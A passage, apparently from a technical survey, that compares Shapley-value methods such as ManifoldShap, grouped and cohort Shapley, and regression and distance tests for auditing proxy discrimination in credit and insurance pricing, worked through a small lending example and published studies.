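Witter and colleagues illustrate interventions with a patient who is given prednisone and made to stop smoking, both of which a doctor can do. Nobody can assign an applicant a different sex or race in that way, so an auditor who writes do(*A* = 1) has to specify what the intervention would change.

Intervening on sex could mean changing the entry on the loan form, as in the marginal version. It could also mean changing what an employer believes about a job applicant's sex, which may change the job but not the person's earlier schooling. Or it could mean changing the person's sex from birth, which may change schooling, job and income, along with much that credit files don't record. For a model that copies the job code in the exact version, sex scores 0 under the first reading. Under the third, it scores 1/4 if sex fully determines the job. Under the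 second, it could score anywhere between these values, depending on how much of the job segregation employers cause.

An auditor could reasonably ask about all three, but a lender is more clearly responsible for the first than for the third. A score is hard to use as evidence against anyone unless the auditor states how to interpret it.

### Which paths are legitimate

An auditor cannot tell from an indirect score, even a correct one, whether the influence is wrongful. Berkeley admitted women to graduate study less often than men, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. Many people regard the choice of department as a legitimate path from sex to admission. Frye, Rowat and Feige build such judgements into asymmetric Shapley values by placing the legitimate columns first, so that the score for sex measures only what sex adds to the prediction once those columns are known.

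They tested this on two synthetic admissions datasets. In the first, sex affected admission only through the choice of department, and the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The rates alone would hardly distinguish the two cases, but the score for sex was zero in the first and clearly above zero in the second.

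The method depends on a sound decision about what is legitimate. Accepting a close proxy for sex as legitimate would nearly clear a model that uses only sex. Suppose an auditor accepts the job code in the 2% version as a legitimate ground for lending, and the model copies sex. For an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, knowing the job code already raises the expected output to 0.98, so sex receives an attribution of only 0.02.

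*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) makes a related objection to fairness methods that approve whole causal paths. If nothing limits how much influence may pass along an approved path, a lender can use that path for redlining, which means refusing loans by neighbourhood to exclude a racial group. For example, a zip code may deserve some weight because it helps estimate the value of the collateral, but a model can give it far more weight than that justifies.

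### Direct and induced discrimination

To set a limit, Grabowicz and colleagues distinguish two ways a protected attribute can affect decisions. Direct discrimination is an unlawful influence of the attribute itself, so that changing the attribute alone changes the decision. Induced discrimination occurs when a new model gives a column associated with the attribute a different influence than it had in the original decisions.

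Their example is a group of loan clerks who set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip codes. With all the variables in standard units, the rate is

$$y=\beta_0-x_{\text{salary}}-x_{\text{race}}.$$

Race is unrelated to salary but has a correlation of *r* with zip code. If a lender trains a linear model on these decisions and leaves out race, the model learns

$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_{\text{salary}}-r\,x_{\text{zip}}.$$

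The model has learned to give the zip code a weight that no clerk gave it. An auditor can detect this by comparing the column's attribution in models trained with and without the protected attribute. This comparison is better evidence of a proxy than a correlated column's high attribution alone, because a column that predicts the outcome for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute would have a high attribution in both models.

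Grabowicz and colleagues made these comparisons with marginal SHAP scores and with a simpler measure, the average effect of changing one column while the others keep their usual distribution. They trained logistic regressions on artificial data and gradually raised the correlation between one column and the protected attribute. When they dropped the attribute, the influence of the correlated column grew with the correlation. Some established fairness methods also shifted influence between columns. In a case where the outcome depended on neither the attribute nor the correlated column, methods that enforce equal approval or error rates increasingly used the correlated column, while two other methods began to use the attribute itself.

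To remedy this, Grabowicz and colleagues train the model with the protected attribute and then, for each applicant, average its output over the attribute's values in the population. In the loan example, this leaves a rate that depends only on salary. On the COMPAS, German credit and census data, the averaged models did not use the attribute and roughly preserved the influence of the two columns most correlated with it. Most competing methods achieved smaller gaps between groups, but usually had lower accuracy or used the attribute. For the COMPAS test, the researchers had removed 500 favourable outcomes for Black defendants to make the bias more visible, so the size of that result does not apply to the original data.

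Both the comparison and the remedy depend on how the model responds to mismatched inputs. In the exact version of the lending example, a model trained with both columns may copy either one. If it copies sex, deleting the sex column raises the job code's marginal score from 0 to 1/2, and the auditor finds induced discrimination. If it copies the job code, the score is 1/2 before and after the deletion, and the auditor finds none. The remedy, averaging over sex, makes the first model return 1/2 for everyone but leaves the second dividing applicants entirely by sex.

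## Restricting the inputs and grouping the columns

An auditor without a causal graph can still repair the marginal calculation. One way is to discard the spliced inputs that look unrealistic. Another is to treat columns that depend on one another as a single player, so that the calculation never separates them.

### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues, who criticised conditional scores for depending too heavily on correlations, propose a method called ManifoldShap. The auditor chooses a region *R* of inputs that count as realistic, and averages the model's output only over spliced inputs inside it:

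$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\mid (x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\in R\bigr].$$

The definition also works with a causal graph, but this is its form when an intervention only changes an entry on the loan form. To estimate it, the auditor trains a classifier *g* that returns 1 for inputs in the region and 0 for the rest, and takes a ratio of two marginal averages:

$$v(S)\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\,g(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]}.$$

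If 60 of 100 spliced inputs fall in the region, the estimate is the average output over those 60. The same classifier works for every coalition. It also works for every model built on the same data, unlike the surrogate used for conditional scores.

In the exact version of the lending example, suppose the region excludes the two mismatched pairs. For the applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, holding sex at 1 leaves only the input (1, 1), so *v*({*A*}) = 1. Likewise, *v*({*Z*}) = 1. The average output is 1/2, so each column scores 1/4, as in the conditional version. If the region includes the mismatched pairs, nothing is discarded and the scores are the marginal ones, which depend on *u* and *w*.

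In the 2% version, the auditor has to choose, because the mismatched pairs are rare but do occur. The table gives the scores of an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1.

| Model | Region | Score for sex | Score for job code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *A* | matched pairs only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *f* = *A* | all pairs | 1/2 | 0 |
| *f* = *Z* | matched pairs only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *f* = *Z* | all pairs | 0 | 1/2 |

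The audit's result depends on what share of applicants the region has to hold. If the auditor accepts 98%, the mismatched pairs can be left out, and the auditor then cannot tell the two models apart, whereas 99.9% requires including those pairs, and the models then look completely different.

Leaving the pairs out also loses information that the conditional version keeps. ManifoldShap is defined only for people inside the region, so the 200 mismatched applicants out of 10,000 get no score. In the conditional version, only their scores revealed which column the model used.

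### Choosing the region

Taufiq and colleagues suggest two ways to find the region. The auditor can scramble some of the columns in real records and train a classifier to tell the scrambled records from the originals. Or the auditor can estimate the density of the data in each part of the space and keep the parts above a threshold *ε*. Densities are not comparable between datasets, so in practice the auditor sets *ε* by choosing what share of held-out records to keep.

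Density estimates need a lot of data when there are many columns. For the standard kernel method, which spreads a small bump of probability around each record, the squared error shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−4/(4+*d*)</sup> for *n* records and *d* columns. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many records with two columns, but 64 times as many with 20. Taufiq and colleagues recommend a variational autoencoder for large files. Sarpong and Commey call restricting the inputs the principled fix, but note that it adds another model to validate.

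In a lending audit, that check should cover small groups separately. A region that keeps 98% of all applicants could leave out two-thirds of a group that makes up 3% of them, and the global scores would not show that those people had dropped out of the audit.

### What the restriction guarantees

ManifoldShap has two robustness guarantees, which limit how far *v*(*S*) can move when someone changes the model. The simpler one applies to any region. If two models differ by at most *δ* at every input in the region, then

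$$\bigl|v_f(S)-v_g(S)\bigr|\le\delta$$

for every coalition. Each Shapley score is a weighted average of differences between two such values, so it can change by at most 2*δ*. If the models agree throughout the region, they have identical scores, whatever they return elsewhere.

The other guarantee is for regions defined by a threshold *ε* on the density *p*(*x*), and it allows larger changes to the model where data are scarcer. If |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| *p*(*x*) is at most *δ* for every input, then replacing *f* with *g* changes *v*(*S*) by at most *δ*/*ε*. In the 2% version, *f* = *A* and *f* = *Z* differ by 1 on pairs that each have a probability of 0.01, so *δ* is 0.01. With *ε* = 0.1, which excludes those pairs, the bound is 0.1 and the actual change is zero. With *ε* = 0.005, which includes them, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because *v*(*S*) can't change by more than 1 when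 outputs are between 0 and 1.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that marginal, causal and conditional values all lack the first guarantee. Their proof for conditional values relies on changing the model's output without limit for the few real people outside the region. The failure matters much less when outputs are probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. In the 2% version, moving *u* and *w* over their whole range changes a matched applicant's conditional score for sex by at most 0.02.

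Restricting the inputs makes the scores robust, but a column the model ignores may then get a nonzero score. Taufiq and colleagues prove that such a column still scores zero if the region limits each column separately and leaves the ignored column unrestricted. A realistic region for a person's sex and job code, however, has to rule out combinations, which is why the job code scores 1/4 when the model is *f* = *A*. Taufiq and colleagues defend this kind of result by pointing to a second model that equals *f* inside the region and zero outside it. That model responds to the job code, and nobody can distinguish it from *f* using only inputs inside the region. But an auditor with access to the deployed program can test inputs outside the region and find out which model the lender has.

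A region that includes every input gives the marginal scores, with no protection from arbitrary outputs. Shrinking the region makes the scores depend less on those outputs but more on how the columns are correlated. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among all averages that ignore the model outside the region, none stays closer to the marginal distribution than theirs. The difference can still be large. In the exact version, half the spliced inputs for each single-column coalition are impossible, so half the probability has to move to other inputs.

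### How ManifoldShap performed

To test the trade-off, Taufiq and colleagues generated two columns with a correlation of 0.85 and used a model that returns the first column and ignores the second. They then changed the model's outputs outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. Both versions had a test error of zero. For 500 points, they counted how often the second column got the larger score.

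| Method | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction on inputs | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | more often than ManifoldShap |

ManifoldShap traded a few mistakes on the original model for far fewer on the changed one. The increase in its mistakes from 4% to 10% is odd, because the scores could not have changed if they had used exactly the region where the two models agree. Errors in estimating the region or in sampling probably caused the increase. The count also treats the original model's unrestricted scores as correct, but someone who wants to know what the decisions track would not count all of the conditional version's 30% as mistakes.

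ManifoldShap also did better in larger files with 100, 200 and 500 columns, where every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.9. After a similar change to the model, it ranked the right column first for more than 80% of points, compared with fewer than half for the conditional estimates and fewer than 10% for the unrestricted scores.

It disappeared when two columns were nearly identical. At a correlation of 0.99, the region is a thin strip, and holding one column fixed leaves only inputs in which the other almost matches it. ManifoldShap then gave the ignored column scores similar to the conditional ones. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because the proxy an auditor most needs to separate from the protected attribute is a near-copy of it.

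In another simulation, one column followed the sine of the other, and Taufiq and colleagues varied how much of the data the region contained. At 100%, the scores were identical to the marginal ones. At 90% and 85%, the scores of the ignored column spread out around zero, but stayed closer to it than the conditional scores did. At 80%, they were no longer centred on zero. No single percentage will be safe for every file, because the effect on the scores depends on the shape of the data.

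Taufiq and colleagues also used two real datasets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime, which contains crime figures and demographic data for American communities. The models they tested based their decisions on race when records were realistic. On 500 held-out records from each dataset, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an irrelevant column first. Marginal and conditional scores ranked an irrelevant column first more often than they ranked race first. However, ManifoldShap was given the right region, where each model behaved consistently, and an outside auditor would have to guess it.

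### Weighting inputs by how common they are

Instead of drawing a boundary, an auditor could give each output a weight that falls as the input gets rarer. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, do this with joint-baseline Shapley values. They fill in the missing features from a fixed reference record *x*′ and multiply the output by the density of the resulting input:

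$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\text{rest}})\,p(x_S,x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

A random version averages this over many reference records. An output for an impossible applicant gets zero weight, so it cannot affect the score.

Yeh and colleagues introduced the density-based notion of robustness that Taufiq and colleagues later used, and proved that conditional values lack it. They also proved that their joint-baseline value function is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms, including linearity in both the model and the density, and this robustness. In a test on census income data, they changed a network's behaviour on unusual inputs while leaving its predictions unchanged for more than 99% of test records. The joint-baseline score for sex fell only slightly, while the marginal score fell sharply and the conditional estimates fell by more than half. The drop in the conditional estimates does not contradict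 the stability theorem for conditional scores, which covers only exact scores.

Joint-baseline values have a more basic fault: they explain the product of the output and the density, not the output. Taufiq and colleagues show this with two independent columns that each follow a standard normal distribution. The model returns exp(*x*₁²/2), so it uses only the first column. The density is proportional to exp(−*x*₁²/2) exp(−*x*₂²/2), and in the product the two terms in *x*₁ cancel:

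$$f(x)\,p(x)\propto e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

The column the model uses therefore has an attribution of zero for everyone, and the full attribution goes to the column it ignores. In a simulation of this case, the random version ranked the wrong column first for all 500 points, while ManifoldShap ranked the right one first for over 98% of them.

Nobody would build a lending model with that formula, but the scores can also mislead when the model is much simpler. Suppose the model in the 2% version returns 1 for everyone. For an applicant with *A* = 1 and *Z* = 0, the random version gives sex and the job code −0.24 each. The model treats all applicants alike, so these scores reflect only that this applicant's combination is rare. An auditor could easily mistake them for evidence of bias against women or men in unusual jobs.

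Joint-baseline scores also require an accurate density for every input, while ManifoldShap requires only a correct classification of which side of the threshold each input is on. In a simulation with 50 columns, Taufiq and colleagues tested both methods with the true density and with density estimates of varying quality. ManifoldShap ranked the right column first for 79% to 81% of points in every case. The random joint-baseline version never exceeded 18%, even with the true density.

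### Scoring a group as one player

Miroshnikov and colleagues avoid having to judge which inputs are realistic. They divide the columns into groups and apply the Shapley formula with the groups as players, so a coalition always contains all of a group's columns or none. If sex and job code are in the same group, the auditor never combines one person's sex with another's job code.

If the groups are independent of each other, grouping the columns makes the marginal and conditional scores agree. Each coalition consists of whole groups, so the known columns are independent of the missing ones and the two value functions are equal. The group scores are therefore as stable as conditional scores, and two models' group scores can't be further apart than the models' outputs for real people.

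In the exact version of the lending example, sex and the job code form one group. The group's score for the applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1 is the actual output minus the average, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, whatever *u* and *w* are. In the 2% version, the score is 0.51 − 0.01*u* − 0.01*w*, which is always between 0.49 and 0.51.

With only one group, this follows from efficiency alone. For a less trivial case, add income to the exact version, recorded as 1 for high and 0 for low, with half the applicants in each category and no relation to sex or job. Let the new model multiply the old output by income, so that an applicant needs a high income to get 1. For an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1 and a high income, the average output is 1/4, and it rises to 1/2 if the auditor holds either the pair or income fixed. The group's score is

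$$\varphi_{\{A,Z\}}=\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)=\tfrac38.$$

It would be a mistake to compute ordinary marginal scores and add up those of the group. Here the sum for sex and the job code is

$$\frac5{12}-\frac{u+w}{24},$$

so it varies from 1/3 to 5/12 with outputs that no applicant ever receives. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that adding works if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Multiplying by income breaks that condition, as would any decision tree that splits on income and then on the job code.

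Grouping also reduces computation, since five groups have only 32 coalitions, however many columns they contain. And grouping copies of a column together recombines the credit that would otherwise be split among them.

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three columns. The first two were noisy versions of one hidden quantity, and the third was independent of them. The outcome was three times the product of the second and third columns, plus noise. They trained two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and GBM, on the same 25,000 rows. The models' predictions were about 0.09 apart, which is small for outputs with a typical size of 1.37. But XGBoost made almost no use of the first column, while GBM used it heavily. As a result, their marginal scores were 0.181 apart for the first column and 0.186 apart for the second. When the first two columns were scored as one group,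 the models' scores were 0.052 apart. The test used a single pair of models and data with a known group structure, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how well grouping works on a credit file.

### What a group score leaves out

The group score does not show which column produces the effect. It is 1/2 for both *f* = *A* and *f* = *Z*, so an examiner cannot use it to tell whether the lender used sex directly or through the job code.

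Some methods first divide the total among groups and then divide each group's share among its columns. The Owen value, for example, averages over only those orderings in which the members of a group come one after another. The column scores then add up to the group score even if the model multiplies columns from different groups. But the second division separates sex from the job code again. In the example with income, the Owen value for sex is

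$$\frac{3(1+u-w)}{16},$$

which can be anything from 0 to 3/8. Miroshnikov and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general: their bound for a single column inside a dependent group still involves the model's outputs on spliced inputs.

A group score also mixes legitimate information with proxy information. Suppose a group contains sex, job code and salary because all three are strongly related. A model that uses salary to judge whether people can repay could have the same group score as one that penalises women. Grouping by dependence makes this mixture likely, because any legitimate column closely related to sex ends up in the same group as sex. An auditor could put salary in a separate group, but the groups would no longer be independent, and the marginal and conditional scores could disagree again.

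A group score of zero is more informative than a high one. Suppose a group contains sex, is independent of all the other groups, and scores zero for every real applicant. The identity that ruled out cancellation for conditional scores also holds for groups, so adding this group to any coalition never changes *v*. The other groups alone therefore determine the model's output for real applicants, and since those groups are independent of sex, the output is too. Because of this independence, every proxy for sex must be inside the group. A zero for a single column would not establish the same result, because a proxy could lie outside that column.

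### Choosing the groups

The guarantee depends on finding groups that are independent, and ordinary correlation is a poor guide because it can miss curved relationships. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient, which detects both curved and straight relationships. It is calculated by dividing the values of two columns into a grid, measuring how much a point's position on one axis helps predict its position on the other, and adjusting for the size of the grid. The coefficient is the highest result over all grids. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the two columns are independent.

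The grouping proceeds as follows:

1. Define the distance between two columns as 1 minus their coefficient.
2. Start with every column in its own group.
3. Merge the two groups with the smallest average distance between their columns, and repeat.
4. Stop when the smallest distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

Miroshnikov and colleagues tried this on seven simulated columns that formed three independent groups. The first group was a quantity and noisy versions of its square, sine and half. The second was two columns that traced a noisy circle, and the third was a single column. With a threshold of 0.7, the method recovered all three groups. The same procedure with correlations joined only the quantity and its half, and left the other five columns ungrouped. A credit file could contain a similar curved relationship, for instance if both the youngest and the oldest applicants tend to have short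 employment records.

In the 2% version of the lending example, the coefficient for sex and the job code is 0.86. Their distance is 0.14, so a threshold of 0.7 puts them in the same group. In the earlier example of a model that approves everyone with a high income, the coefficient for sex and income is only 0.03, so income stays outside the group even though more men than women have high incomes. The group that contains sex then has a marginal score of zero, but in the exact version its conditional score for a high-income man is 0.05. A discrepancy of that size may be tolerable, but it shows that a marginal group score of zero does not guarantee equal approval rates when the groups are only nearly independent.

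Raising the threshold until income joins the group would remove the discrepancy, but it would also remove most of the information in the scores. The scores are the ordinary marginal ones when every column is its own group, and when all columns form one group, the only score is the output minus the average output, whatever the model. The merging procedure produces the groupings in between, so an auditor can report scores at several thresholds and check whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. Each new grouping requires a new calculation, because group scores at one threshold can't in general be derived from those at another.

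An auditor can also use knowledge of the file to group columns. The six monthly bill columns in the Taiwanese credit data are an obvious group, and an auditor who knows that a lender computes one column from two others can put all three together. This knowledge is especially useful where the coefficient fails. Because the coefficient compares columns two at a time, it misses the earlier case in which two yes-or-no columns matched for women and differed for men. Sex and the two halves of its proxy are independent in every pair, so the procedure would leave all three in separate groups.

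## Measuring proxy discrimination from recorded decisions

Restricting inputs and grouping columns both make an audit less dependent on invented applicants. An auditor can avoid invented applicants entirely by analysing the decisions a program has already made about real people. This also works when the program's owner won't let anyone else run it.

### Narrowing a cohort

Cohort Shapley, the method that Mase and colleagues applied to the COMPAS ratings, needs only a file of people and the decision each of them received. To explain one person's decision, the auditor chooses a coalition of columns and finds everyone in the file who matches that person on all of them. These people form the cohort *C*<sub>*S*</sub>, and the value function is their average decision:

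$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i\in C_S}\hat y_i.$$

The cohort is the whole file when the coalition has no columns. Each added column narrows the cohort, and a column's score is the resulting change in the cohort's average decision, averaged over all orderings. Race can therefore have a score even if the program never received it, as long as the auditor's file records it.

Cohort Shapley uses the conditional value function and computes the averages by counting, so the two-column example gives the same scores as before. The methods differ when the program uses information missing from the auditor's file. Two people can then match on every recorded column but receive different decisions, and cohort Shapley explains the average of their decisions rather than each person's own.

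COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and Mase and colleagues coded a rating of 5 or more as 1, a prediction of reoffending. Their file had five columns: race, sex, age, number of prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony. Across the 5,278 defendants, race added an average of 0.067 to the prediction for Black defendants and subtracted an average of 0.101 for White defendants. The scores for race must average zero over the whole file, and about 60% of the defendants were Black, so the larger figure for White defendants does not mean that race affected them more strongly.

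An auditor can score other recorded quantities in the same way, such as false positives, the people rated likely to reoffend who did not. But a race score for false positives is hard to interpret. Suppose that in both groups 60% of the people rated high-risk reoffend, and that the tool identifies 60% of those who do. If half of one group reoffends and 40% of the other, the false positive rates must be 40% and 27%. Race would then affect false positives even though the tool was equally reliable for both groups by the first two measures.

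### When nobody else matches

*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) compares eight attribution methods. Of these, only cohort Shapley works from the predictions alone. Its drawbacks are that the computation needed for exact values doubles with every added column and that the auditor has to decide which values count as a match.

That decision can determine the result. Suppose the exact version of the lending file also contains an application number, the model copies sex, and the auditor scores only those two columns. No two applicants share an application number, so the cohort that matches on it contains only the applicant, and the cohort's average is the applicant's own output. For an applicant with *A* = 1, sex and the application number each score 1/4. An exact income or date of birth would get credit for the same reason, whether or not the model used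 it.

Mase and colleagues avoided most of this by grouping age into three bands and prior convictions into five. This leaves 120 possible combinations of values, with an average of 44 defendants each. But banding can shift credit from the banded features to race. For example, one band holds everyone with one to three prior convictions. If Black defendants in that band had more convictions on average than White defendants, and the tool responded to each conviction, the difference would appear as an effect of race. An auditor can check for this by narrowing the bands, but only until the cohorts become too small to give reliable averages.

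### Distance from an acceptable price

Cohort Shapley gives sex a score whenever decisions differ between men and women, even if the only reason is a difference in income. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) also uses records of what each group's insurance claims cost, to separate proxy discrimination from legitimate differences in risk.

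They start from the way a model infers a missing attribute. Let *μ*(*x*, *d*) be the expected claims cost of a person with characteristics *x* in group *d*. An accurate model that is not told the group averages these costs, weighting each group by the probability that someone with characteristics *x* belongs to it. The weights change with *x*, which is how the other columns come to stand in for the group. Lindholm and colleagues therefore define a price *π* as free of proxy discrimination if the weights are the same for everyone:

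$$\pi(x)=c+\sum_d v_d\,\mu(x,d).$$

The weights *v*<sub>*d*</sub> cannot be negative or add up to more than 1, and *c* is a fixed amount. For any other price, they find the closest price of this form and divide the mean squared difference by the variance of the original price:

$$\mathrm{PD}(\pi)=\frac{\min_{c,v}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(X)-c-\sum_d v_d\,\mu(X,d))^2\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi(X))}.$$

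The result is 0 for an acceptable price and 1 if no acceptable price comes closer than a flat rate.

In the 2% version of the lending example, suppose the risk of default is 10%, plus five points if *A* = 1 and five points if *Z* = 1. An accurate model without the sex column predicts 10.1% for people with *Z* = 0 and 19.9% for those with *Z* = 1, a difference of 9.8 points. Five of those points come from the job code itself, and the other 4.8 come from inferring sex. The closest acceptable prediction has a difference of five points, so the measure is (4.8/9.8)², or 0.24. It would be 0 if all ten points of risk came from the job code, and 1 if they all came from sex.

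In the exact version, though, the auditor cannot tell from the records how much of the risk comes from each column, so the measure could be anything from 0 to 1. The auditor never runs the lender's model on a mismatched applicant but still has to estimate *μ* for one, so the problem of unrealistic inputs recurs in the auditor's own model.

Lindholm and colleagues tested the measure on motor insurance records covering 165,511 policy-years and five ethnic groups. A price that left out ethnicity had a distance of 0.00277, which means the typical gap from the closest acceptable price was about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. The effect was concentrated among drivers aged about 20 in one group, which made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the others. Removing proxy discrimination reduced the differences between the groups' average prices but did not eliminate them.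 These differences accounted for 6.4% of the variance in prices when the price only left out ethnicity, and 5.3% when it was free of proxy discrimination.

To find out which columns are responsible, they apply the Shapley formula to the difference Λ between the price and its closest acceptable counterpart. The value of a coalition is the variance of Λ that its columns explain:

$$w(S)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\Lambda\mid X_S]\bigr).$$

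Dividing the scores by the variance of the price makes them add up to PD. A neural network trained on real policies estimates the conditional averages, so this step needs no spliced inputs. A rating factor that the insurer kept confidential had the largest score. One of its values applied to 17% of the most affected group but to less than 2% of every other group, as one would expect of a proxy.

Two columns had negative scores. Exact scores of this kind cannot be negative, because knowing another column never lowers the variance that a coalition explains. The negative scores must therefore be estimation errors, although Lindholm and colleagues suggest that these columns reduce proxy discrimination. Errors of that size could also account for some of the small positive scores.

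A large distance can also arise without a proxy. If an insurer adds a surcharge at random, the distance rises because claims costs do not justify the surcharge, even though the surcharge is unrelated to ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues consider such differences undesirable anyway, but an auditor looking for proxies should first check whether the column predicts the protected attribute.

### A shift in a coefficient

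Huang and Hooker test for proxies by fitting two regressions to an insurer's prices, a comparison that Colorado's insurance regulator proposed in a draft rule. One regression explains the price *P* by a suspect variable *W* and accepted risk factors *L*, and the other adds the protected attribute *A*:

$$P=m+\phi W+\gamma L+\varepsilon,\qquad P=m'+\phi' W+\kappa A+\gamma' L+\varepsilon'.$$

If adding *A* to the model changes the coefficient on *W*, that coefficient had included part of the association between the price and the protected attribute. Huang and Hooker flag the variable if the change is statistically significant and is more than 10% of the original coefficient. The 10% threshold is their judgement of what is material, and they advise setting it before looking at the data.

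The meaning of a shift depends on which variable the auditor's regressions predict. The table shows the results of the test for the job code in the 2% version, with the same default risks as in the previous example and no other risk factors.

| Outcome in the regressions | Coefficient without sex | Coefficient with sex | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a model that copies sex | 0.96 | 0 | 100% |
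| Output of a model that copies the job code | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Output of an accurate model without the sex column | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0% |
| Actual defaults | 0.098 | 0.05 | 49% |

The accurate model infers sex from the job code, but the test finds no shift in its output because the job code alone fully explains that output. The shift appears only when the auditor uses actual defaults. Its square, 0.24, is the distance given by Lindholm and colleagues' measure. In the exact version, the auditor cannot fit the second regression because the two columns are identical.

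Huang and Hooker applied the test to prices that 34 insurers quoted for the same driver in 923 Illinois zip codes. The suspect variable was the average claims cost in the zip code, and the protected attribute was whether most residents were not White. The usual formula for the standard error treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. Correcting this reduced the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. The shift became significant for all 34 insurers, up from none, and it exceeded the 10% threshold for 16 of them.

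The correction matters, but the shifts are weaker evidence about proxies than they appear to be. In least-squares regression, the shift equals *κ* multiplied by a number that measures how well the suspect variable predicts the protected attribute, given the accepted factors. That number depends on the zip codes and not on the insurer. In the published figures, Metropolitan Property & Casualty has a gap in log premium of 0.356 between the two kinds of zip code and a shift of 0.033, while Garrison has a gap of 0.087 and a shift of 0.008. The ratio of shift to gap is about 0.09 for both insurers. The shift is therefore largely a rescaled version of the price gap, which could come from any rating factor missing from the regressions.

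The threshold also produces some odd results. The test flagged USAA Casualty, which charged about $35 a year more in mostly non-White zip codes with comparable risk, but did not flag State Farm Mutual, which charged $92 more. The test divides the shift by the original coefficient, so an insurer whose prices respond only weakly to local claims costs can exceed the threshold with a small price gap.

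Huang and Hooker judge the gap itself with a separate test, which an insurer passes only if the data show that the gap is within a set tolerance. All 34 insurers failed, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year. These results come from quotes for one kind of driver and from the make-up of neighbourhoods, so they do not show how any insurer treats individual customers.

### When the auditor has to guess race

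All these methods need the protected attribute. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often infer it from name and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the resulting errors for about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex.

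By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. But of the people whom the software labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White, and it labelled about a third of Black voters White. A coefficient based on these labels is a mixture of the true group averages:

$$\tilde\beta_j=\frac{1}{\tilde n_j}\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k,$$

where *n*<sub>*k*→*j*</sub> is the number of people in group *k* who receive label *j*, and *ñ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the total number with that label. If everyone had the average premium of their true group, people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than White voters, and people labelled White would pay $0.37 more. The gap between the labels would shrink to $1.71.

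In the actual premiums, however, the gap between the labels was $3.42, larger than the true one. The software's errors depend on where people live. It tends to label White residents of mostly Black areas as Black, and Black residents of mostly White areas as White. Premiums also vary by area, so the gap between the labels reflects differences between neighbourhoods as well as between races. When Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. For Asian voters, the labels made the gap without these controls too small, so an auditor cannot assume either that the error favours the insurer or that it counts against it.

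This is especially a problem when testing zip code as a proxy, because the software uses the address to guess race, so zip code will predict the guess better than it predicts actual race. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the tests without disclosing it to the insurer. Lindholm and colleagues point to the option of estimating each group's costs from the policies where ethnicity is known.

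### From drivers of disparity to proxies

Lenders used attribution tools to look for the causes of disparities before these measures existed. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and Stanford researchers evaluated tools from seven companies alongside open-source ones. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, FinRegLab's updated 2023 report, found that tools could identify columns associated with a disparity, but that removing a few of those columns was a poor way to reduce the disparity. Automated searches for alternative models offered better trade-offs between disparity and accuracy. Removing a few columns is unlikely to help much when a file contains many near-copies of them.

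A later paper, *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), still divides up the whole disparity. It treats men and women as the two players in a Shapley game, then splits each group's score among the columns. With two players, the difference between the groups' scores is just the difference in their approval rates divided by a baseline rate. The new information comes from the second step, which needs more than the classifier's recorded decisions because it evaluates the classifier with some columns missing. In census income data, the paper traces the gap between men and women to age, working hours and marital status. Like the tools in FinRegLab's evaluation, the method identifies columns that contribute to a gap, whether they predict income, sex or both.

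The distance measure is an advance because it separates the part of a price that reflects each group's costs from the part that comes from guessing the group. But it counts any difference that expected costs explain as acceptable, even if past discrimination produced that difference, and it cannot show whether a column is a legitimate basis for lending decisions.

Recorded decisions also cannot always show what the program computes. In the exact version of the lending example, an auditor cannot tell from them whether the model copies sex or the job code, although removing the sex field would disable only a model that copies sex.
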